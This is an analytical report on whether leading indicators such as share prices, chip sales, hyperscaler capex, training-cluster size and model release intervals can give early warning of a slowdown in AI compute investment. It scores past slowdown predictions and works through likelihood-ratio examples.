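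Doubling every quarter would mean growing 16-fold in a year, so this was clearly a jump to a new generation and not a trend. Broadcom's AI chip revenue tripled over the year to $16.7 billion, and the company expects $21.7 billion in the following quarter. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said the AI business might double in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. As with the trillion dollars of capex, that would be a record year but with slower growth.

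### From sale to installation

A chip maker records a sale months before anyone can train a model on the chip. Server makers first build the chips into racks, which the data center's owner then installs, connects and tests. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that this takes between half a quarter and two quarters, most likely about one, for the Nvidia chips that OpenAI rents. Chips also sit unused if the building has no power yet.

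Chip sales run about three months ahead of installed capacity, and further ahead of any model trained on it. They have almost no lead over capex, because chips and servers make up most of that spending. At Alphabet, servers and network equipment made up about 65 percent of infrastructure investment in the third quarter.

Orders come earlier than sales, but usually only the buyer and its suppliers know about them. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7* reports that the company told clients in August 2025 that TPU orders had risen sharply, and in September that Anthropic would be a major customer. Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal in October. This suggests that contacts among suppliers can reveal orders a month or two before companies announce them. However, SemiAnalysis sells this research, so it has a strong incentive to advertise its successes and leave out its mistakes.

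### What the AI companies spend

Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about 4 times a year and OpenAI's about 3 times, according to Epoch AI.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $0.43bn | $2.5bn | $6.8bn | Nearly $10bn in Q3 alone |
| OpenAI | | $6.8bn | $16.3bn | $50bn planned for the year |

Yearly growth varies widely around these averages. Anthropic's spending grew almost sixfold in 2024 and only 2.7-fold in 2025, which might have looked like a slowdown. By the third quarter of 2026, its annualized spending was close to $40 billion, six times the 2025 total.

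A developer's cloud bill usually changes direction later than the investment behind it, because the cloud company buys the chips upfront and the developer pays rent on them for years. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion every year in capacity for one developer and recovers each year's investment at $1 billion a year over five years. Ignoring interest and profit, the developer pays $1 billion in the first year, $2 billion in the second and $5 billion in the fifth, so its spending grows fivefold while investment stays flat.

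This measure still shows whether developers can pay for the capacity already under construction. If they can't, the cloud companies will have to cut back.

The figures come mostly from leaks and occasional statements, and different methods can disagree. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from its power use and, separately, from its cloud bills. The estimates for the end of 2025 were close, at 1.7 million and 1.6 million H100-equivalents respectively, but those for the end of 2024 were 384,000 and 506,000. OpenAI's capacity therefore grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the first method and 3.2-fold by the second, a difference large enough to hide a considerable slowdown. Judging by cloud bills, Anthropic spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI in 2025, but an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's by the end of that year. Fast growth late in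 the year or cheaper chips could explain that gap.

### Construction starts, delays and cancellations

A construction start is often the first visible sign of an investment decision, and most of the spending on chips comes a year or more later. A complete count of starts would therefore be a good early measure. But Epoch AI's database grew from 86 sites in mid-September 2026 to 99 in late November, and some of the 13 additions were existing projects that the analysts hadn't covered before. A usable series would have to follow a fixed region and count each site from the date when work on it began.

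Permits can appear earlier still, and they show which projects are in trouble. In September 2026 Oracle was still seeking an air permit for its data center in New Mexico, and Bloomberg had reported that a gas pipeline for the site was behind schedule. In Wisconsin Oracle was working with regulators on a grid supply. Its managers said that neither site would affect their forecasts for the fiscal year to May 2027. Even if they are right, the projects could still be late, because both appear to be Stargate sites, which Epoch AI didn't expect to be complete until late 2028.

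Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are holding back data centers, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) World Energy Outlook of November 2026. Developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland plan far more data centers than the grids can now support, and the agency expects that some will never be built.

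The IEA projects that, under governments' stated policies, data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure. AI accounts for three quarters of the increase, or an average draw of about 44 gigawatts. Nesov forecasts that a single leading AI company will have 40 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030. If even two companies reached that capacity, the IEA's projection would probably be too low. Growth in AI computing will slow well before the end of 2030 if the IEA is right, regardless of what investors want.

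Delays are an ambiguous sign of investment. A late grid connection pushes spending into the next year, which lowers capex now and may raise it later. This seems to explain Microsoft's $5 billion cut. Cancellations are more serious, but another company may take over the site, as Microsoft did in Abilene. Rental prices again help distinguish a shortage from weak demand, and Oracle's renewals in the summer of 2026 are consistent with a shortage.

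### The fall in AI shares

Share prices react to news within minutes, long before any company changes an order. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, lost 5.5 percent and closed about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

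Spending did not fall with share prices. On October 29 Alphabet's shares dropped almost 13 percent, the worst day in its history, just after it reported record capex and promised a significant increase for 2027. Amazon's shares dropped about 7 percent that evening, after it also promised higher spending. Share prices reflect expected profits, and investors can expect lower profits because a company plans to spend so much.

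Share prices may also fall for reasons that have little to do with demand for AI. Alphabet's cloud revenue more than doubled in the quarter, but growth in its search business slowed from 17 to 12 percent, and investors worried that AI was drawing users away from search. Chip makers' shares can fall because investors expect lower profit margins, in which case chips would get cheaper and the same money could buy more computing power. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) listed worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

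Lower share prices can still reduce investment later by making it more expensive to raise money. This matters most for companies that spend more than they bring in, which in late 2026 included Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. A forecaster could reasonably treat the autumn fall as a reason to watch new loans and orders more closely. If companies cut their 2027 plans in the next earnings reports, the fall in share prices would have preceded the cuts by about three months. If they don't, the fall was a misleading sign, at least for near-term spending.

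### The measures compared

The leads and lags below are relative to a turn in the growth of spending on AI compute. They are rough estimates based on construction and delivery times, because investment in AI compute hasn't yet gone through a downturn in which they could be measured. The estimates for cluster size and release intervals assume that neither sign reveals a developer's private doubts early.

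| Measure | Place in the chain | Lead or lag | Delay in publication | Main source of error | Direction in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Expectations, before any order | May lead by months | None | Profits, interest rates and politics also move prices | Down sharply |
| Guidance for next year | Plans | Leads by up to a year | 3–4 weeks after the quarter | Vague wording, low first figures | Up, by an unknown amount |
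| New orders and contracts | Commitment | Leads by months to 2 years | About a month, if disclosed | Long contracts, customers who can't pay | Up at Oracle |
| Construction starts and permits | Start of building | Leads chip spending by 1–2 years | Weeks to months | Incomplete coverage, abandoned projects | No consistent count; delays reported |
| Chip rental prices | Demand for existing capacity | May lead new orders | Days to months | New chip deliveries also move prices | Up in the summer |
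| Chip sales | Delivery | About the same time | Up to 3 months | Estimates off by 1.5 times, chip generations | Up about 2.5 times a year |
| Hyperscaler capex | Spending | Reference point | 3–4 weeks after the quarter | Leases, late deliveries | Up 84% in a year |
| AI companies' compute spending | Use of capacity | Lags by months to years | Irregular | Leaks, different definitions | Up 3–4 times a year |
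| Training cluster size | Capacity in use | Lags by 1–2 years | Weeks to months | One site may serve several users or runs | Largest site still growing |
| Release interval | Finished model | Lags by 1½–2½ years | None, but the current gap is unfinished | Which releases count, pauses, updates | Shorter between GPT generations, longer between recent flagships |

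## Earlier predictions of a slowdown and what followed

Since 2018, analysts have cited trends in training compute, gaps between model releases, disappointing models and cancelled leases as signs of an AI slowdown. Spending on AI compute kept growing after each one. Growth in the large cloud companies' total capital expenditure paused in 2019 and 2023, but neither pause had much to do with AI.

### The bend around 2018

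In May 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute behind the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11-fold a year. Reports such as *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), made the figure well known.

Growth in training compute was probably already slowing when OpenAI published "AI and Compute" in May 2018. In 2024, Epoch AI found that growth for the top ten models by training compute had slowed at some point between late 2016 and mid-2019, most likely around January 2018.

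The estimated slowdown in growth depends on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that DeepMind released in 2017. Most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce data, so it's debatable whether they belong in the same series as language models. They used so much compute for their time that including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. The estimate also depends on whether the fitted line can jump at the break or only change slope.

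| Growth per year after the break (90 percent interval) | With AlphaGo | Without AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| Slope changes, no jump | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) |
| Slope changes, with a jump | 4.4× (3.7–5.3) | 4.8× (3.8–6.0) |

Compute takes 23 months to grow tenfold at the lowest of these rates and 18 months at the highest.

The slowdown had looked much worse in 2022, when Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of large models had grown only 2.3 times a year since 2016. That estimate used less data and a different definition of a large model. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest training run of March 2023, but GPT-4 used more than six times as much.

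Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers could scale up very quickly at first because early experiments were tiny compared with the computing power available. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to arrange. On this account, growth slowed because scaling up became harder, and doubts about AI had nothing to do with it.

The break also came about a year before cloud capex paused in 2019, but nobody could have used it as an early warning, because its date is uncertain by almost three years and the analyses that found it came out long after the pause ended.

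### The cost forecast of 2022

Lohn and Musser assumed that training compute would keep doubling every 3.4 months and estimated what that would cost. They priced training on Google's chips at about $450 per petaFLOPS-day, the amount of computation done in one day at 10^15 operations per second.

| Date on the old trend | Cost of the largest run | About as much as |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million | |
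| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | A year of the Apollo program, as a share of today's GDP |
| June 2026 | More than US GDP | |

Even if the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Chip supply set a similar limit, since by the end of 2025 a single training run would have needed every AI chip in every data center for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might already have broken.

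They were right that growth would slow. By March 2023, a training run on the old trend would have used about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, 80 times what GPT-4 used. OpenAI probably didn't do a run of roughly that size until GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Their estimate for GPT-4 was also good. They assumed it would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and calculated a minimum of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the actual figure.

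But growth slowed only from 11-fold a year to four- or fivefold. Knowing when a trend will become unaffordable shows roughly by when growth must slow, but not what the new rate will be. Lohn and Musser expected progress to depend more on algorithms and specific applications, and advised the US government to prioritize talent over computing power. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, which covers a follow-up report, still found that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing, partly because open-source developers mostly downloaded small ones.

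Companies improved their algorithms and bought far more chips. Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew by 72 percent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 66 to 78 percent.

### The wait for GPT-4 and talk of an AI winter

In September 2021, the wait for GPT-4 became longer than any previous gap between GPT generations, and it lasted another 18 months. Anyone using release intervals as a warning sign would have been worried throughout those 18 months. Lohn and Musser thought OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for products, such as the programming model Codex.

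Training compute stayed on trend. If it had grown fourfold a year from GPT-3, it would have reached 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and fivefold growth would have brought it to 3 × 10^25. GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25. OpenAI had made one large increase in compute when it might have made two smaller ones.

The combined capex of Amazon, Google and Microsoft grew by only a few percent in 2022 and was flat in 2023, at $127 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Most of the weakness came from Amazon, which had doubled its warehouse network during the pandemic and then cut back. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI with chips, raised its capex by 45 percent in 2023. The combined totals are therefore only weak evidence that the long wait was a correct warning.

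By early 2023 some commentators expected another AI winter, a period when interest and funding collapse, as they had in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Few relied on gaps between model releases. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, pointed to a Tesla recall, the embarrassing launch of Google's Bard chatbot and the strange behavior of Microsoft's Bing. The investor William Eden argued that AI was too unreliable to be very profitable, and that compute would probably grow no more than another hundredfold.

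After GPT-4's release, one commenter concluded that progress had already slowed, because the gap before GPT-4 was nearly three years, compared with about one year before GPT-3. The same commenter thought investment might hold up anyway, because businesses had barely begun to use existing models.

Grunewald (2023), in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, replied to Eden and put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5 percent. Grunewald defined a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI. This is much more severe than a slowdown, since investment could stop growing altogether without meeting the definition.

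Grunewald thought the earlier AI winters happened mainly because AI failed to produce impressive results, and that this time it was producing them. Disappointment alone might not cause a winter. Self-driving cars had missed expectations for years, yet their developers raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above the yearly average of the previous decade.

The forecast period runs until 2030, but the AI winter it predicted did not begin in the next two years. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* reports that combined capital expenditure at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft grew by about 62 percent in 2024 and 66 percent in 2025, when it reached $416 billion.

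### A power limit after GPT-5

In April 2024 one forecaster gave a 33 percent chance that growth in the number of chips per leading training run would slow significantly right after GPT-5. The argument was based on electricity supply. GPT-4 had needed roughly 15,000 to 25,000 chips and 15 to 25 megawatts. If GPT-5 used ten times as many chips, it would need about 250 megawatts, more than any known data center could supply. Another tenfold increase would take 2.5 gigawatts. If a site that size took four years to build, the number of chips per run could grow by a factor of only 1.8 a year.

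The forecaster listed several reasons the claim might be wrong, including that GPT-5 might be smaller than expected and that developers might train across several sites. In a later note, the forecaster conceded that the possibility of training across several sites probably invalidated the claim.

GPT-5 was smaller than the forecast had assumed for its starting point. The electricity became available fairly quickly, and Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt by June 2026, a little over two years after the forecast.

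Whether the number of chips per run has grown is harder to judge. xAI was running jobs on more than 150,000 chips in February 2025, while OpenAI has disclosed only that GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000. If Astra's total was close to that minimum, the record number of chips per run may not have risen since early 2025, even though each newer chip performs much more computation. The forecast could then be correct as worded, but for a reason that has little to do with electricity.

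A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a 33 percent forecast was. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. This forecast scores 0.11 if growth didn't slow and 0.45 if it did, while a 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 either way.

### Disappointing models in late 2024

In one week of November 2024, several news organizations reported that the leading developers were struggling to get better results from larger models. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that the schedule for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* collected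 these reports and predicted that developers would keep being disappointed as they scaled up the same kind of model.

The reports were largely accurate. Orion became GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon withdrew from developers. Claude 3.5 Opus never came out.

The earlier predictions of a slowdown were wrong about investment. The four companies' capex grew slightly faster in 2025 than in 2024, and Grok 4 set a new record for training compute in July 2025.

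The bad news that came from three leading developers at once is the best test so far of the idea that disappointing models lead companies to cut spending. The news was public, and it concerned the practice that justified giant clusters. Companies kept buying chips, partly because reasoning models, which had appeared two months earlier, gave them another way to use compute.

Bad news was also easy to ignore in 2025 because all four companies still brought in more cash than they spent on capex. Amazon only barely did, bringing in $139.5 billion and spending $134.7 billion. Now that the four together spend more than they bring in, the same reports might do more damage.

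### Microsoft's dropped leases

The alarm in February 2025 concerned orders for data center capacity, which should show a slowdown earlier than models do. *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) reported that, according to the brokerage TD Cowen, Microsoft had cancelled leases for a couple of hundred megawatts, let agreements for more than a gigawatt expire and stopped turning preliminary agreements into leases. TD Cowen first guessed that Microsoft had too much capacity. Shares in the electrical equipment makers Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy fell.

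Three days later, the same analysts attributed the pullback instead to OpenAI's move to other suppliers, such as Oracle, and said the overall effect on demand for leased data centers was neutral. In March they raised their estimate of the capacity Microsoft had abandoned to 2 gigawatts and said that Google was taking it up abroad and Meta in the US (Babu and Lamba, 2025, *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*).

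Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin (2025), in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*, pointed out that the 2 gigawatts Microsoft cut were covered only by non-binding letters of intent. Microsoft still had binding leases for about 5 gigawatts that would open between 2025 and 2028. Patel and colleagues thought it mattered more that Microsoft had also frozen 1.5 gigawatts of its own construction due in 2025 and 2026, even though the sites had power and permits.

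By November 2025 Microsoft was looking for capacity again and renting it from smaller cloud companies at a lower margin. Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025) estimated in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* that Microsoft had paused more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity that it would otherwise have built by 2028. Oracle, Meta, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon had taken many of the sites Microsoft gave up.

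The capex figures show both halves of the story. The 2026 column uses the companies' October guidance.

| Capex growth | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 83% | 56% | 44% |
| Amazon, Google and Meta | 54% | 70% | 84–91% |

Microsoft's growth slowed after the freeze while its rivals' growth sped up. The drop in leasing was therefore an accurate sign of a slowdown at Microsoft but a misleading one for the industry as a whole. Microsoft's growth of 83 percent would have been hard to sustain in any case.

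The news about the leases also came later than it could have. Microsoft stopped signing new leases after the second quarter of 2024, but Patel and colleagues told their clients in December, and the public found out the following February. By then, most of the advance warning had been lost. Even so, Microsoft stopped signing before there was any sign of trouble with the models, since OpenAI was still training GPT-4.5 in the summer of 2024.

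### The capex pauses of 2019 and 2023

Capex by the world's largest cloud and internet companies rose 43 percent in 2018, to almost $120 billion, according to Capacity Media. But Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operator Capex Takes a Breather in Q1* (2019) found that capex at 20 companies in the first quarter of 2019 was 2 percent lower than a year earlier, excluding Google's $2.4 billion purchase of Manhattan real estate in 2018. Second-quarter capex was also down 2 percent, mainly because of a 37 percent drop at Chinese companies, according to Synergy Research Group's *A Steep Q2 Decline in China Prevents Hyperscale Operator Capex Growth* (2019).

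Spending recovered in the second half of 2019. Total spending rose 1 percent for the year, while data center spending rose 11 percent, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operator Spending on Data Centers up 11% in 2019* (2020). A sharp cut at Apple pulled down the total. Fitzgerald calculated that capex at Amazon, Google and Microsoft grew 32 percent in 2020.

No measure clearly changed direction before spending fell. In Fierce Network's *Data center capex for U.S. hyperscalers drops year over year*, analyst Alan Weckel attributed the drop to cheaper components, better use of existing servers and stocks of equipment that companies had already bought. Cheaper components reduce spending without reducing the amount of computing. Arista, which sells network equipment, lowered its forecast because Microsoft was buying less, but only in May, after the first-quarter drop in spending.

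More warning signs preceded the 2023 pause. In December 2022 the research firm Dell'Oro predicted that growth in data center capex would fall from 28 percent to single digits as companies began using equipment they had already bought, according to Lightwave's *Hyperscale data center capex to pause for 'digestion' in 2023* (2022). Two months later S&P Global (2023) noted that revenue growth at Amazon's cloud business had dropped from 27 percent to the mid-teens, and that Meta planned to spend about as much in 2023 as in 2022, after a 66 percent increase the year before.

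Growth in data center spending slowed over the next few quarters. Fierce Network's *Cloud service providers slow spending on data center capex* reported that capex at the four largest US companies grew 19 percent in the first quarter, the least in seven quarters. For the second quarter, Dell'Oro Group's *Microsoft and Google Still in Expansion in 2023* (2023) recorded a 2 percent decline across a wider group of cloud companies. In the third quarter, capex at the top four grew only 1 percent, with double-digit cuts at Amazon and Meta and a large increase at Microsoft, according to Data Center Frontier's *Dell'Oro Previews Q3 Data Center Capex Assessment for Major Cloud Providers* (2023).

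Customers' spending and company guidance therefore weakened a few months before capex did. Guidance also improved before capex recovered. In early 2024, Google expected "notably larger" capex and Amazon expected an increase, and both then raised it by more than half.

AI investment boomed during the 2023 pause in total capex. Nvidia's quarterly H100 sales rose more than sevenfold from the start of the year to the end, while companies cut back on ordinary servers and warehouses. Total capex was therefore a very poor guide to spending on AI compute that year. AI now makes up so much of total capex that the two could hardly diverge that far again.

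Release intervals would not have helped identify either pause in capex growth. The wait after GPT-2 did not exceed the previous wait until October 2019, when capex was already recovering. The much longer wait for GPT-4 ended in March 2023, just as capex growth was fading. Cluster size would not have helped either, because the record size may not have changed from 2018 to 2021, a period that included both the 2019 pause and the 32 percent rebound that followed.

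### US telecom networks around 2000

AI compute has never had a bust, so evidence about the order in which indicators change during one has to come from another industry. US telecom companies borrowed heavily in the late 1990s to lay optical fiber. WorldCom, one of the largest, promoted the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12-fold a year. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T, estimated that traffic was only doubling about once a year.

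| Measure | When it turned |
|---|---|
| Share prices | The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000 |
| Borrowing | Lenders became much more cautious during 2000 |
| Suppliers' sales | Nortel disappointed investors in October 2000, and Cisco's sales dropped in early 2001 |
| Telecom companies' capex | Peaked in 2000 and fell by about half by 2003 |
| Finished networks | Global Crossing completed its worldwide network in mid-2001 |
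| Bankruptcies | Global Crossing in January 2002, WorldCom in July 2002 |

Share prices and credit turned down first, suppliers' sales fell at about the same time as spending, and companies completed their networks later. Zarnowitz's work on factories would suggest this order. A completed network is the closest equivalent to a record training cluster, and Global Crossing completed its network about half a year before going bankrupt.

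Even the best measure, a fall in the Nasdaq, had a poor record. The index had also lost almost 30 percent between July and October 1998, yet telecom companies kept raising their spending for two more years. The price of network capacity had been falling steeply before the peak, which should have been a warning. But new equipment kept increasing how much data each fiber could carry, so it was hard to tell whether prices were falling because of a glut or technical progress.

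The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Telecom companies used only a small part of the fiber they had laid, while in 2026 AI companies ran short of chips and rental prices rose. Many telecom builders were young companies that relied on borrowed money. Most AI spending comes from companies with large profits from other businesses, although they too have started to borrow. Fiber lasts for decades, so the glut took years to clear. Chips lose most of their value much sooner, and a company that stopped buying them would fall behind within a few years. Telecom also had no equivalent of a training run or a model generation, so its history can't be used to test whether an AI developer's choices reveal its doubts.

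### The score

The table covers 11 cases, too few to calculate a success rate for any sign. Hindsight also influenced which cases were included, because people remember alarms that made headlines and forget minor alarms and years when a sign correctly stayed normal. The four alarms between April 2024 and August 2025 all happened in the same boom, so they are closer to one test than to four.

Spending on AI compute hasn't yet slowed for long, so these cases can show how a sign produces false alarms but not whether it would detect a real slowdown. Both correct warnings relied on measures other than release intervals and cluster size, and neither was about AI. Predictions are scored on whether investment slowed, and capex growth refers to Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft unless the table names other companies.

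| Date | Sign | Prediction | Investment afterwards | Training compute afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2000 | Falling share prices | Lower telecom profits | Telecom capex fell by about half by 2003 | | Correct |
| About 2018 | Slower growth in the largest runs | None at the time | 20 companies' capex up 1% in 2019, then a rebound | Up 3.3–4.8× a year | Unresolved |
| May 2019 | Arista's lower forecast | Less buying by Microsoft | Recovery within months | GPT-3 a year later | Too late |
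| September 2021 | Long wait for GPT-4 | Slower progress | Total capex flat in 2023, but AI chip sales soared | On trend | False alarm |
| January 2022 | Cost and supply of chips | End of the 3.4-month doubling | Total capex flat in 2023, but AI chip sales soared | Up 4–5× a year, not 11× | False alarm, though right about the trend |
| December 2022 | Dell'Oro's forecast | Pause in data center capex | Near-zero growth by mid-2023 | On trend | Correct for total capex only |
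| Early 2023 | Unreliable products, high costs | AI winter | Up 62% in 2024 and 66% in 2025 | Record up about 25-fold by July 2025 | Wrong so far, open until 2030 |
| April 2024 | Limited electricity | Slower growth in chips per run (33%) | Up 66% in 2025 | Record still rising, chip count unclear | Unresolved |
| November 2024 | Disappointing models | More disappointment from scaling | Up 66% in 2025 | New records in 2025 and probably 2026 | False alarm |
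| February 2025 | Microsoft's dropped leases | Too much capacity | Up 66% in 2025, about 75% expected in 2026 | New records in 2025 and probably 2026 | False alarm, except for Microsoft |
| August 2025 | GPT-5's smaller training run | Less need for giant clusters | Up 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | GPT-6 Astra far larger | False alarm |

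## How much the two signs should change a forecast

A sign is evidence of a coming slowdown only if it appears more often before slowdowns than at other times. The false alarms since 2018 show that long release intervals and small training runs also occur while investment is growing fast. Neither sign should therefore change a forecast by much unless a calculation supports the change.

### The likelihood ratio

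The calculation starts with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the sign if a slowdown is coming / chance of the sign if it isn't

If the ratio is 1, the sign is no evidence at all. To apply it, a forecaster turns the probability into odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), multiplies by the ratio and converts back:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

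The numbers in this example are invented. A forecaster starts with a 15 percent chance of a slowdown within two years, or odds of 0.176 (15/85). Suppose the release interval lengthens in 60 percent of cases when a slowdown is coming and in 40 percent when it isn't. Seeing a longer interval then multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 0.265, and raises the forecast to 21 percent. Next, the largest training cluster turns out smaller than the last one. If that happens in 50 percent of cases before a slowdown and 25 percent otherwise, the odds double and the forecast rises to 35 percent.

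Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the other more likely, whether or not a slowdown is coming. A shift to post-training would break this assumption. A developer might train on a smaller cluster because it needs less pretraining, and also release the model later because the new methods take time to work out. Suppose that, because of such shifts, both signs appear in 40 percent of cases before a slowdown and 20 percent of other cases. The combined ratio is then only 2, and the forecast is 26 percent instead of 35.

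| Signs seen | Independent: chance with / without slowdown | Forecast | Shared cause: chance with / without slowdown | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30% / 10% | 35% | 40% / 20% | 26% |
| Longer interval only | 30% / 30% | 15% | 20% / 20% | 15% |
| Smaller cluster only | 20% / 15% | 19% | 10% / 5% | 26% |
| Neither | 20% / 45% | 7% | 30% / 55% | 9% |

If the two signs share a cause, the estimate is 26 percent after a smaller cluster, whether or not the release interval also lengthens. A forecaster who would raise the estimate when the signs appear has to lower it when they don't, as the bottom row shows.

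A sign's usefulness also depends on how often it appears. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a way to measure usefulness for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters, wrote 75 questions about AI risk, and asked eight forecasters how each answer would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They scored each question by the share of a forecaster's uncertainty that its answer would remove on average. The best question scored about 6 percent, and most others scored under 2 percent.

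On the same measure, the longer interval in the example removes 2.4 percent of the uncertainty about a slowdown, and the smaller cluster removes 4.2 percent. Together they remove 6.6 percent if they are independent and 4.9 percent with the shared cause. These scores are respectable by that study's standards, but more than 90 percent of the uncertainty remains.

### Where the percentages could come from

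The GPT series gives a rough idea of how often the signs appear when no slowdown is coming. The gap between releases was longer than the previous gap in two of four comparisons, and spending on AI compute kept growing after both. One model in six, GPT-5, used less training compute than its predecessor. These rates of 50 and 17 percent are not far from the 40 and 25 percent in the example.

But with two out of four, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 7 to 93 percent. So even if the 60 percent figure were exactly right, a longer release interval could move the forecast from 15 percent to anywhere between 10 and 61 percent.

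There is no data on how often the signs appear before a slowdown, because spending on AI compute hasn't yet slowed for long, so a forecaster can only reason from the mechanism. By default both signs lag a slowdown, so the example's 60 and 50 percent assume that developers' private doubts, or disappointing models, usually affect releases and clusters first. If this instead happens before one slowdown in five, and the signs appear at their ordinary rates before the other four, the ratios fall to 1.1 and 1.2. A longer release interval then moves the forecast from 15 to 16 percent, and both signs together move it to 19 percent. These small changes are easier to defend than a jump to 35 percent, since the one developer known to have doubted larger training runs, OpenAI in 2025, went on buying chips.

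### How long a break in the trend takes to show

The record for the largest data center has a fitted trend, so one can calculate how long a real slowdown would take to become visible. Suppose growth in the record drops from 3.3 to 1.7 times a year. In natural logarithms, the gap between the record and the old trend widens each year by:

ln 3.3 − ln 1.7 = 1.19 − 0.53 = 0.66

Epoch AI's 90 percent range for late 2027 extends about 0.36 log units, or a factor of 1.4, on either side of the trend. The record would fall outside that range after about six and a half months (0.36 / 0.66 = 0.54 years).

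The record for training cluster size starts to fall behind its trend only when the sites that open are smaller than the trend requires, roughly two years after companies decide to order less. If they decided in January 2027, the record would start to fall behind in early 2029 and leave the trend's range that summer, after a two-year forecast made in December 2026 had already expired.

The size of the break matters a lot, as does the true growth rate before it.

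| What happens | Gap widens per year | Time to leave the range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stops completely | 1.19 | 4 months |
| Growth falls from 3.3 to 1.7 times a year | 0.66 | 6½ months |
| Growth falls from 3.3 to 2.5 times a year | 0.28 | 16 months |
| Growth was really 2.3 times all along and doesn't change | 0.36 | 12 months |

The bottom row shows a false alarm. Growth of 2.3 times a year is at the low end of Epoch AI's simulations, so it is a real possibility. Someone using the trend of 3.3 times a year would then see the record fall below the range within a year, even if nobody had changed their plans.

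The table also assumes that the record starts exactly on the trend. If it starts at the top of the range, a drop in growth to 1.7 times a year takes 13 months to show instead of six and a half. The range widens as the trend extends further beyond the data. The standard formula gives a range of about 0.47 log units at the end of 2028, when a break would take about ten months to show. Refitting the trend with newer records would narrow the range, but once growth has slowed, the new points pull the line down and hide the break. It is therefore better to set the line in advance and not refit it.

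The bigger problem is that the record for cluster size rises in jumps. Epoch AI fitted its line to new records on the dates they were set, so the range applies to a record when it is set, not months later when it is still waiting to be beaten. Colossus 1 held the record at 100,000 H100-equivalents for 168 days, until February 2025. By the end of that period it was at about 60 percent of the fitted trend and below the range, even though investment in AI compute was booming.

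The same mistake would have produced an alarm in December 2026 if Colossus 2 hadn't grown sooner than expected. If Epoch AI's projection of 1.8 million H100-equivalents for February 2027 is right, the standing record will fall below the range in about May. The drop is already predictable from construction, so it should barely change a forecast.

A careful forecaster would compare only new records with the range, and so would have to wait for one. If record size grows 3.3-fold a year, a site twice as large as the last record opens about every seven months. At 1.7-fold a year it takes almost 16 months, so data are scarcest when forecasters most need them. One low record wouldn't be enough to establish a break, because Epoch AI's margin of error for capacity, a factor of 1.3, covers most of the distance from the trend to the edge of the range. A break would therefore probably take a year or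 more to establish after openings slow, and three years or more after the decision that caused it.

Release intervals would not show a slowdown any sooner than cluster size would. The wait after GPT-6 Astra won't exceed the median of the five earlier intervals until December 2027, or the longest until June 2029.

### Few cases, hidden numbers and flexible definitions

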